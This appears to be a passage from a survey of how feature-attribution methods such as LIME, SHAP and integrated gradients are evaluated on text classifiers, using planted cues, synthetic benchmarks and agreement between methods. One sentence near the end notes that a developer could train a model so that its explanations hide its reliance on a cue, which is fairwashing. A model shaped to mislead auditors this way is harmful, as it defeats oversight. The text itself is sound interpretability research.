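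She then tests two explanation methods. Method X ranks "qav" first in 180 of the 200 speeches and Method Y in 90, so their precision is 0.90 and 0.45. With 200 speeches, the margins of error are about 4 and 7 percentage points, so chance can't account for the gap. The four speeches whose predictions did not flip should not count, because the token may not have decided those predictions. Without them, Method X ranks "qav" first in 176 to 180 of 196 speeches, which hardly changes the result.

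The swap check has to come first because the same counts could favor either method, depending on its result. If swapping the token had flipped only 10 predictions, the token would probably have mattered little in the other 190 speeches. Method X would then have ranked a nearly irrelevant token first in at least 170 of those speeches, and Method Y in at least 80. Neither method would look good, but Method Y would look better.

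Models sometimes ignore cues that their designers expected them to use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both pictures correctly, and still did so when it was shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than chance when shown only the central ones. An explanation that left out the central object would have been correct, even though the designers had meant both objects to matter.

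If the researcher had added "qav" only to Party A's own speeches, a party classifier could ignore it in the same way, because the speeches already contain other evidence of the party. Assigning the tokens at random prevents this. In about half the copies, the token points to one party and the rest of the speech to the other, so the model can label those copies correctly only by using the token.

Swapping also avoids much of the trouble with deletion tests, since both versions of the speech contain a token that the model saw in training. But a flipped prediction doesn't prove that the token was the most important word. Suppose that, before the logistic step, the model adds up +5 from one word, −4 from another, and either +3 from the token "qav" or −3 from "qbv". The total is 4 with "qav" and −2 with "qbv", so the prediction flips, although the first word contributes more than the token. A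 method that ranked that word first would be correct but would still lose a point. This should be uncommon, because it requires large contributions to nearly cancel, but it means that even a correct method might not get a perfect score.

### Which methods found the cue

Bastings and colleagues planted their cues in sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained BERT and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of network that processes text word by word. All the models passed the checks. Those trained with cues labelled at least 99.7% of the altered test texts correctly, while those trained without them labelled 50% correctly. Adding the cues lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

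The table gives the precision of five methods, averaged over the three datasets. The first two use the gradient, which is a list of numbers for each word. "Gradient, size" takes the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers, and "gradient, mean" takes their average. "Gradient × input" multiplies each number by the corresponding number in the word's representation and adds the results.

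| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
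| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The size of the gradient was by far the best method for finding the planted cue in BERT, but one of the worst for the LSTM. Some researchers consider it unsuitable because it is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against a label. That is a drawback for someone who wants to know which words point to the left and which to the right.

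Small details of how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean, which lets positive and negative numbers cancel, lowered precision for BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the mean, found one-token cues only 12–13% of the time. Integrated gradients was also sensitive to its baseline. The BERT scores in the table come from a baseline made of markers for hidden words. With a baseline of zeros, the usual choice for text, precision was the same as for gradient × input, at about 0.43 to 0.45. A study that reports using integrated gradients without naming the baseline therefore leaves out information readers need.

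A precision of 0.5 on a two-token cue often means that the method found one token and missed the other. On ordered pairs in the Wikipedia comments, the size and the mean of the LSTM's gradient had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60. But to find both tokens, a reader had to go down the ranked list to the 13th word on average when using the size, and to the 21st when using the mean.

These are good reasons to prefer some methods over others for a BERT classifier of speeches, but the evidence is limited. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, all the texts were in English, and every task had two labels.

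### Other sources of known answers

Researchers have other ways to obtain a reference explanation without asking annotators. Some show what information the model used, but others show only what it should have used, so the researcher needs a reason to believe that the model did use it.

| Source of the answer | What the researcher knows | Does this establish what the model used? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue with a swap check | The output follows the cue | Yes for the cue, no for the other words |
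| Linear model | Every weight | Yes |
| Hand-built network | Every weight and its purpose | Yes |
| Formal language | The rule that makes a string correct | Only if nothing but the rule would give perfect accuracy |
| Synthetic table | The formula behind the labels | Only if the model cannot use correlated features instead |
| Question answering | The sentence that contains the answer | Not without a further check |

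A linear text classifier needs no planted cue, because its weights show what each word contributes. Someone could run LIME on the Slovenian support vector machine and see whether it recovers "grims". This would test LIME on real political text, with all its correlated words, but the test would be easy because a linear model has no interactions between words for LIME to misrepresent. The same model couldn't test gradient × input, because that method's scores on a linear model are exactly the weights times the word counts.

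**Hand-built networks.** Zhang and colleagues set the weights of an image network by hand instead of training it. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and picks the most common one, so every pixel of those colours matters equally. With 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, it is about as complex as a small ordinary network. An explanation method failed if its F1 score against the relevant pixels was below 0.5.

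Integrated gradients passed when its baseline was the actual background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the baseline was black. Text has no background colour, and nobody knows which baseline is right for a speech. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, located the relevant pixels but was poor at distinguishing those that counted for the predicted colour from those that counted against it. If the same happened with a party classifier, the highlighted words would be relevant, but words that counted against the predicted party could be shown as counting for it.

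The hand-built network also provides a rare check on deletion tests. Zhang and colleagues used it to check a related test, which adds pixels back in order of importance and tracks the output. The test's ranking of explanation methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking when the network ignored unfamiliar colours. The correlation was 0.02 when they made the network respond erratically to those colours. The evidence comes only from images, but it supports the worry that incomplete speeches can distort a deletion score.

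A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to separate correct strings from strings with one symbol changed. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are irrelevant. A network that makes no mistakes has almost certainly learned to compare the first two symbols, because there is little else it could use.

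Some methods score pairs of symbols instead of single ones, which could show, for example, that "cut" matters only next to "support". When zeros stood in for missing symbols, none of the pair-scoring methods tested ranked the first two symbols as the strongest pair every time. Several did when the replacements came from other correct strings. In a second language, made up of properly nested round and square brackets, two methods scored perfectly and a third almost perfectly when each bracket was replaced with one of the other type.

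This did not hold for English. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to a RoBERTa model that judges whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and checked whether the strongest pairs matched the grammatical links between words. Zeros, which had done badly on the brackets, gave some of the best scores. Perhaps success on formal languages doesn't predict success on real ones, or perhaps RoBERTa relied less on those links than they had assumed. They could not tell which, because they didn't know what the model used for English, as they had for the formal languages.

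*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes how synthetic tables can mislead. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model can be very accurate using only C and D, and an explanation that correctly names C and D would then be marked wrong. According to the paper, earlier generators of synthetic data, including the one in the XAI-Bench benchmark, cannot rule this out.

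Their own generator makes all the features independent within well-separated clusters of data points, and randomly chooses which features affect the labels in each cluster. They prove that any accurate model must then rely on the right features. But because the features are independent within clusters, the data lack the correlations between words that make speeches difficult.

**Question answering.** *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) tests explanations on ordinary text, using datasets in which each question comes with a passage and the location of its answer. The model's task is to classify whether the passage answers the question. When it correctly predicts "yes", the sentence containing the answer should be the most important one. The passages came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews.

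They anticipated the objection that the answer sentence is only what the model should use. They reply that the question has no answer without that sentence, so a good model must depend on it. They tested this on two models. On the main Wikipedia dataset, keeping only the answer sentence lowered the probability of "yes" by 0.04 for one model and 0.03 for the other, while removing the sentence lowered it by 0.70 and 0.62.

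Rychener and colleagues say that this model's probabilities changed by either 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means that the model still predicted "yes" for about 38% of the passages after the sentence containing the answer was removed. That sentence was almost always enough for a "yes", but often not necessary, and in those passages other sentences may have mattered just as much.

The table shows how often each method picked the answer sentence on that dataset, with each sentence scored by adding up its words' scores. The second model is the one with the doubtful 38%.

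| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91% | 75% |
| Integrated gradients | 86% | 67% |
| LIME | 70% | 58% |
| SHAP | 66% | 55% |
| Random | 25% | 25% |

Every real method did worse on the second model, perhaps partly because its answer key is less accurate. LIME and SHAP were also at a disadvantage because Rychener and colleagues were limited to 100 altered versions of each passage, while LIME's default is 5,000. The gradient here is a sum of positive and negative numbers, much like the mean that did badly in the planted-cue test. The two results don't contradict each other, because finding the right sentence is easier than finding the right word, and the models and tasks differ. But a researcher can't assume that the best method on one test will be best on the other.

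### The 2026 synthetic framework

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published their framework in September 2026. It measures what the model uses instead of assuming it. They change one part of an input and record the change in the output:

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

The value g serves as the true importance of that part. Because g comes from the model itself, the model doesn't have to be accurate.

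They applied this to three kinds of data, none of them text. The first consists of black-and-white silhouettes of artificial birds, from which they can remove a wing or a beak. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are like those the model was trained on. The second consists of time series that record the distance from the centre of each bird to each point on its outline. The third is a table with three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Here they lower a feature by one step instead of removing it.

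The comparison covered nine methods, including RISE, which hides random parts of the input; two versions of T-SHAP, which adapts SHAP to time series; and LORE, which learns from artificial cases close to the one it explains. The main score takes the smaller of the estimated and true importance for each feature and adds up these values. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
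|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | | 0.636 |
| SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | | 0.642 |
| T-SHAP, regions | | 0.386 | |
| T-SHAP, windows | | 0.424 | |
| LORE | | | 0.784 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable across all three kinds of data. Their rankings of individual methods deserve less weight than this conclusion. On the silhouettes, the scores of the three gradient-based methods varied widely between pictures, with standard deviations of about 0.43, so the small differences between methods mean little. A second measure, which tests whether a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, reversed the order. LIME came first with 0.93, and the gradient scored 0.50, the same as a random map.

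The gradient's high score on the table, 0.980, seems almost built into the test, because the test defines "true" importance as the change in output after a step of only 0.01. SHAP and integrated gradients measure contributions relative to a baseline, so they could measure these exactly and still score badly here.

A version for political text would need a classifier trained on speeches with missing phrases. The researcher could then remove one phrase at a time and treat the change in the classifier's output as the phrase's correct importance. This is still a deletion test, even though the classifier was trained on incomplete speeches, so it could give redundant words an importance of zero.

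### Cues that nobody suspects

In a planted-cue test, the researcher knows which token to look for, but an analyst reading explanations of a real classifier usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the analyst's situation with X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. They planted a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class.

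Their check resembles the swap. They took pictures that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. They treated the model as relying on the cue if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

When a model relied on the tag, explanations of pictures with the tag usually highlighted it, but an analyst looking at pictures without the tag had nothing to notice. The same would happen with a classifier of speeches. If a politician's surname occurs in 2% of speeches and someone reads explanations of 20 randomly chosen speeches, there is a 67% chance that none of those speeches contains the name. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to choose inputs that contain it and explain the output for the class it points to, but this does not help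 someone who has no suspicion yet.

The methods also gave many false alarms, often highlighting the tag even when the model ignored it. On the dog pictures, each explanation was scored on its visual similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Plain gradients scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. The method seems to have responded to the tag itself, although the first score alone would have suggested that it detected the model's reliance on the tag.

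A strange token in a speech may attract highlights in the same way. The researcher who planted "qav" should therefore also run Method X on the classifier trained without it, using speeches with "qav" inserted. If the method ranks "qav" first in 170 of 200 of these speeches, its original result of 180 out of 200 is weak evidence that it is faithful. Bastings and colleagues' protocol already provides a suitable model for this control.

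Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had been told about possible cues. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a picture, from a ranking of influential training examples, or from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a user-defined concept. The table shows the median answers for classifiers that relied on a planted cue.

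| What people saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Among people who had not been told what to look for, no explanation led to a clear rejection of the faulty classifier. Explanations seemed to make them more cautious, as the faulty classifier's median rating fell from 4 to 3, but those who saw influential training examples also gave the normal classifier a 3. TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty classifier, and it did so only when they had been told what to look for.

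Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure of how well different types of explanation reveal unknown cues, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. The disagreement is about images, where a person can see a tag at a glance, and an odd word halfway through a long speech may be easier to miss.

### From a token to a tone

Failing a planted-cue test is strong evidence against a method, because there is little reason to trust it with subtler cues if it can't find a single word that decides the prediction. Passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because one word rarely identifies the speaker's party in a real speech.

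A method can pass the planted-cue test and still be nearly useless for a speech whose evidence is spread over many words. Suppose the method's score for each word contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A planted token that contributes 4 points before the logistic step will stand out easily. In a speech where forty words contribute 0.05 points each, the total is 2 points, enough for a probability of 0.88. But the error's standard deviation is six times each word's contribution, so the top of the ranking would be mostly noise.

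Published results suggest that explanation methods do worse when the cue is more spread out or the text is longer. When the cue grew from one token to two, LIME's precision for BERT fell from 0.99 to 0.75. Bastings and colleagues also found that most methods did worse on longer texts, and even their full reviews averaged only about 200 words. The blurred background is the image cue most like a tone of voice, because it has no sharp outline and isn't confined to one spot. Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attributions did poorly at revealing it even when the researchers knew about it.

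Researchers could make the test more like political text in stages. They could plant a real phrase, such as a form of address, instead of a meaningless token, and have it match the label only 80% of the time. They could also spread the cue across several common words, such as "also", adding them all to each Party A speech so that no single word determines the prediction. The swap check would still work if they swapped all the words at once.

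Framing and tone are harder to test this way. A researcher could rewrite every speech in both a combative and a conciliatory style, tie the style to the label, and confirm that switching styles flips the predictions. That would show that the model relies on the rewriting, but not which part of it the model uses. A combative version may have shorter sentences, more questions and harsher adjectives, and the model might use only one of these. Even if the researcher knew that it used all three, there would be no correct ranking of words to compare with a feature attribution, because sentence length is not a property of any one word.

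## If two explanation methods agree, are they right?

Researchers cannot plant a cue that reproduces the tone of a real speech, but they can always run a second explanation method on the same prediction. If LIME and integrated gradients both rank "unemployed" first, that ranking seems more trustworthy than if only one method does. How much more trustworthy it is depends on why the methods agree.

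### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies when they would consider two explanations to be in disagreement. Almost all of them (24) thought that the scores themselves were not comparable, because LIME gives the coefficients of a linear equation and SHAP gives shares of the model's output. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these answers into measures that include the following:

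- Feature agreement is the share of the top k words that appear on both lists.
- Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same position on both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared word only if both methods score it as evidence in the same direction.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of words that both methods put in the same order, for a set of words that the user chooses.
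- Rank correlation compares the two orderings of such a set. It is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

In the invented sentence about the unemployed, Method 1 ranked "unemployed", "cut", "support" and "government" highest, and Method 2 ranked "also", "unemployed", "Speaker" and "cut" highest. The two lists share two of their four words, so feature agreement is 0.50. Neither shared word is in the same position on both lists, so rank agreement is 0. If the methods gave "unemployed" the same sign but "cut" opposite signs, sign agreement would be 0.25.

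A feature agreement of 0.50 can easily arise by chance. Two random lists of four words from an eleven-word sentence share 4 × 4/11 = 1.45 words on average, for an average agreement of 0.36. Of the 330 possible lists, 155 share at least two words with Method 1's list, so nearly half of all random lists would agree with it at least as well as Method 2's does.

The measures that use chosen words can give almost any result, depending on which words are chosen. Both methods rank "unemployed" above "cut" and "cut" above "government", so pairwise rank agreement and rank correlation are both 1 for these three words. Adding "also" lowers them to 0.50 and −0.20.

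### How often methods disagree

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree in some way. Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses a regression), plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They report using eight models and four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news and photographs. The only text model was an LSTM that sorted sentences from news articles into four topics with 91% accuracy.

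For this model they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but it is a strict measure, and random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. Plain gradients and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% for random lists. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. The methods clearly responded to some of the same things, but an analyst who swapped one for another would often report different words.

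Krishna and colleagues found more severe disagreement for text than for tables, and suggest that disagreement may get worse as the number of features grows. Part of the difference may come from how agreement was measured. The data on defendants had only seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five must then share at least three features, and random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. A score of 0.7 would be no better than chance for the defendants but a strong result for the news sentences, which have more features.

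Agreement between methods also depends on the size of the units they score. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Scoring phrases or sentences of a speech instead of single words might similarly increase agreement, but the explanation would be less precise.

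In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the comparisons that included it and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation better matched intuition. The paper also reports that 86% of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work either relied on arbitrary rules of thumb (seven people) or had no way to resolve the disagreements (five). The other two used measures such as faithfulness.

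Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested agreement on more models in *Order in the Court*. They explained an LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two datasets of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives their results for film reviews. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP scores for neural networks. Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

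| Pair of methods | Full reviews, LSTM | Full reviews, DistilBERT | Single sentences, LSTM | Single sentences, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

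Across all five datasets, average agreement was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding pairs of methods in which one is built on the other. At 0.11, two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Most recent party classifiers are closer to DistilBERT than to an LSTM, so the lower figure is more relevant.

Tau, however, gives every pair of words equal weight, including pairs that hardly affect the output. If two methods rank the same ten words highest in a 200-word speech, in the same order, and rank the other 190 at random, their tau would be only about 0.10, although an analyst who read the top ten words would see two identical explanations. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the study, shows a sentence for which nearly every method highlights "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01.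 The effect is smaller in short texts. In a 20-word sentence, full agreement on the top five words would give a tau of about 0.45 even if the rest were ranked at random, so the low scores for DistilBERT on single sentences do suggest disagreement about words near the top.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading explanation methods by how well they agree. Grading them this way assumes a single ideal ranking, but several rankings may be equally faithful summaries of a complicated model. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests instead. In the 2022 version they also suggested asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, but that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

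They perhaps conclude too little from the low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which they take to mean only that the two methods are not interchangeable. If both methods estimate the same Shapley values from the same baseline, accurate estimates would agree, so at least one method must approximate those values poorly for DistilBERT.

### Different questions about the same model

Most pairs of methods are designed to estimate different quantities. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight common methods all fit a linear formula to the model near the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which the formula should match the model, and in their loss, which defines a good match. Some match the model's outputs, and others match its gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP both delete words and match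 outputs, but they weight the resulting fragments differently. Plain gradients use only tiny changes to the input, while integrated gradients shrink the whole input towards zero.

A small classifier shows how much these choices can matter. It starts at a probability of 0.40 for Party A. It adds 0.40 if a speech contains "unemployed", "benefits" or both, and 0.10 if it contains "reform". A speech with all three words gets 0.90. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the change in probability.

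| Method | "unemployed" | "benefits" | "reform" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| LIME, each deletion cuts a fragment's weight to a quarter | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| LIME, each deletion cuts a fragment's weight to a half | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Occlusion and the first version of LIME rank "reform" highest, while the second version of LIME and SHAP rank it lowest. None of these rankings is wrong, because deleting "reform" changes the output more than deleting "unemployed" does, but "unemployed" accounts for a larger share of the rise from 0.40 to 0.90. Two researchers using LIME can also get opposite rankings if their software uses different settings, just as integrated gradients gave different results with different baselines in the planted-cue tests.

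Explanation methods can disagree even when the model is linear. If "cut" has a weight of 0.9 and occurs once, while "unemployed" has a weight of 0.5 and occurs four times, the gradient ranks "cut" first (0.9 against 0.5), but gradient × input ranks "unemployed" first (2.0 against 0.9). Krishna and colleagues found a similar split in tabular data on defendants and loan applicants. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

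Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any explanation that fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d, where d is the largest error that the best linear formula makes over all possible inputs. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out, because one explanation can be right everywhere. For other models, it rules out a single explanation that is best for every purpose. Some methods can still be better than others for a given purpose, because the proof constructs the second neighbourhood around an input that the explanation gets wrong, and that input may not matter to any researcher.

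When they tested explanations on health and credit data by setting features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added small amounts of noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Before comparing methods on speeches, a researcher therefore has to decide whether to study the effect of deleting a word, replacing it or something else.

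Different lists can also come from different trained copies of a model. If "unemployed" and "benefits" nearly always occur together, one copy may rely on the first word and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such correlations no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In this example, a faithful ranking has to differ between the two copies, so it is not stable. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that order the features differently by importance, which seems likely for party classifiers. Researchers who compare methods should therefore apply all of them to the same trained copy.

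### Agreement on the wrong answer

Explanation methods can agree exactly and still mislead an analyst. Suppose a classifier gives Party A a probability of 0.50 for a speech with neither "cut" nor "benefits", 0.70 with only "cut", 0.80 with only "benefits" and 0.60 with both. For the speech with both words, the SHAP score of "cut" is the average of its effect when it is added first (+0.20) and when it is added second (−0.20), which is 0. Integrated gradients also gives "cut" a score of 0 if the classifier computes its output as 0.50 + 0.20c + 0.30b − 0.40cb, where c and b are 1 if "cut" and "benefits" are present and 0 if they are absent. LIME does too if it weights all four combinations of the words equally. All three methods give "benefits" a score of 0.10. An analyst could conclude from these scores that "cut" has no effect, although removing it from the speech raises the probability from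 0.60 to 0.80.

Deleting "cut" from the speech raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.80, a larger change than the 0.10 that all three methods credit to "benefits". An analyst relying on the three methods would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier ignores "cut". Each method's score is a correct average, and the scores agree because all three methods give equal weight to situations where "cut" raises the probability and situations where it lowers it. Occlusion would disagree with them, giving "cut" a score of −0.20, and would correctly answer the analyst's question.

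Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the scores sum to the model's output minus the model's average output at the baseline. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

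Someone then uses the scores to decide between two claims about the model near the input, such as that its output does or does not respond to a feature. By the theorem, no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem requires that features take more than a few different values, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region around the input, and that the class of possible models includes almost any local behaviour. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not.

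The theorem concerns the worst case, where a rule fails if it goes wrong for any model in the class, including models nobody would train. It therefore doesn't show that SHAP is useless for a typical party classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, for randomly drawn polynomial models and in experiments on eight table and image datasets, but they did not test text. The theorem's formal conditions don't cover features that record only whether a word is present, although the example with "cut" shows that a score of zero can mislead there too.

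Their remedy is to state the question precisely and then run the model many times. If an analyst wants to know whether the classifier reacts to "cut", the simplest check is to change that word in many speeches and see how the outputs change. Deleting the word leaves an incomplete speech, which can distort the result, so replacing it with a natural alternative may be better. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also reaches a pessimistic conclusion, that explanations of single predictions reveal nothing about a model unless one can assume that the model is simple or robust.

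Agreement is still evidence that two methods are right if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that each method ranks the most important word first in 60% of eleven-word sentences and otherwise picks one of the other ten at random. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right word in 36% of sentences and on a wrong one in 1.6%, so a word they agree on is right 96% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every sentence but are right only 60% of the time.

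Published results suggest that different methods' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the methods that agree most are often those with related calculations. Agreement between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP is weak evidence that either is accurate, while agreement between LIME and a gradient method is stronger evidence. Agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP provides evidence of intermediate strength, because both run the classifier on incomplete texts. If BERT reacts oddly to such texts, both methods can be wrong at once.

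When two methods disagree, a researcher also can't assume that both are right and simply measure different things. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, the size of the gradient ranked a single planted token first in 99% of texts, while gradient × input did so in 43%. In at least 56% of texts, the two disagreed because gradient × input failed to put first a token that determined the label. The same kind of test could show how strongly agreement indicates a correct explanation for a party classifier. A researcher could plant a token, run two methods, and compare how often a method's top-ranked word is the planted token when the methods agree and when they disagree.

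### Training models so that explanations agree

Disagreement can also be reduced by changing the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × classification loss + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term falls as the correlation between two methods' scores rises, and λ sets the term's weight. The experiments used plain gradients and integrated gradients for this term, on three tabular datasets about bank marketing, house prices and electricity, each with six or seven features.

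On the housing data with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training had not used, rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. Accuracy fell as λ increased, but the networks remained more accurate than linear models. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

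Consensus training might have made the methods agree on uninformative scores, so the researchers added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one appeared among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. This is good evidence that the explanations had not become random, but it doesn't show that they ranked the useful features correctly. A method could keep every random feature out of the top five and still credit "benefits" when the model uses "unemployed".

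Consensus training also made the networks more nearly linear, which could make the explanations more accurate, since a linear formula describes such a network better. But linearity does not fully explain the agreement, because agreement hardly improved when the researchers made networks more linear by penalising large weights, a common technique. Consensus training also changed something else about the networks, and without a known correct explanation it is hard to tell whether that change made the explanations more accurate.

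The explanations also describe a different model from the one the methods disagreed about. A party classifier trained this way might stop distinguishing "cut taxes" from "cut benefits", because that distinction depends on a combination of words. The methods would then agree about a classifier that had lost a distinction a political scientist wanted to study. If a nearly linear classifier is accurate enough, a logistic regression on word counts is a simpler choice, since researchers can read its weights directly. A developer who wants to hide a model's reliance on a newspaper's name could also train the model so that several methods agree in attributing its predictions to harmless adjectives, as with the attacked models in the fairwashing tests.

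### LIME and SHAP in misinformation research

Some recent papers on misinformation treat both agreement and disagreement between explanation methods as favorable. In *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability*, Patel, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa and DistilBERT to classify claims about COVID-19 and celebrity news as real or fake. Both LIME and SHAP gave high scores to "vaccine", "hoax" and "fake", which the researchers take as support for the reliability of the system's decisions. SHAP gave more weight to "hoax" and LIME to "microchip", which they take as a sign that the methods complement each other. If overlap and differences are both read as favorable, no comparison of the two word lists could count against either method.

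The comparison also mixes differences in method and scope, because Patel and colleagues used LIME for single texts and SHAP for the whole dataset. A rare word like "microchip" can matter greatly in one text and hardly at all on average, whichever method computes the scores. To separate the two effects, they would need LIME and SHAP scores for the same texts, and averages of both over the dataset.

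In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) went further by using deletion tests to compare SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on an LSTM and a convolutional network. The articles were mainly about politics. The table shows the average fall in the output as they removed the top-ranked words one by one.

| Method | LSTM | Convolutional network |
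|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.473 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.440 | 0.616 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.441 | 0.650 |

SHAP did best on the LSTM and worst on the convolutional network. These scores support Siwek and colleagues' conclusion that no method is best for every model. They cannot establish the further conclusion that each method has distinct explanatory value, because two methods can get similar scores by finding the same words or different ones. The comparison also has no random baseline, so it cannot show how much of each fall would have occurred if words had been deleted at random.

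Their data illustrate another limit of agreement. All the true articles came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from sites that fact-checkers had flagged, so a classifier could do well by recognising the agency's name or house style. If all three methods then highlighted "Reuters", they would correctly describe the model, but their agreement would not show what makes news false.

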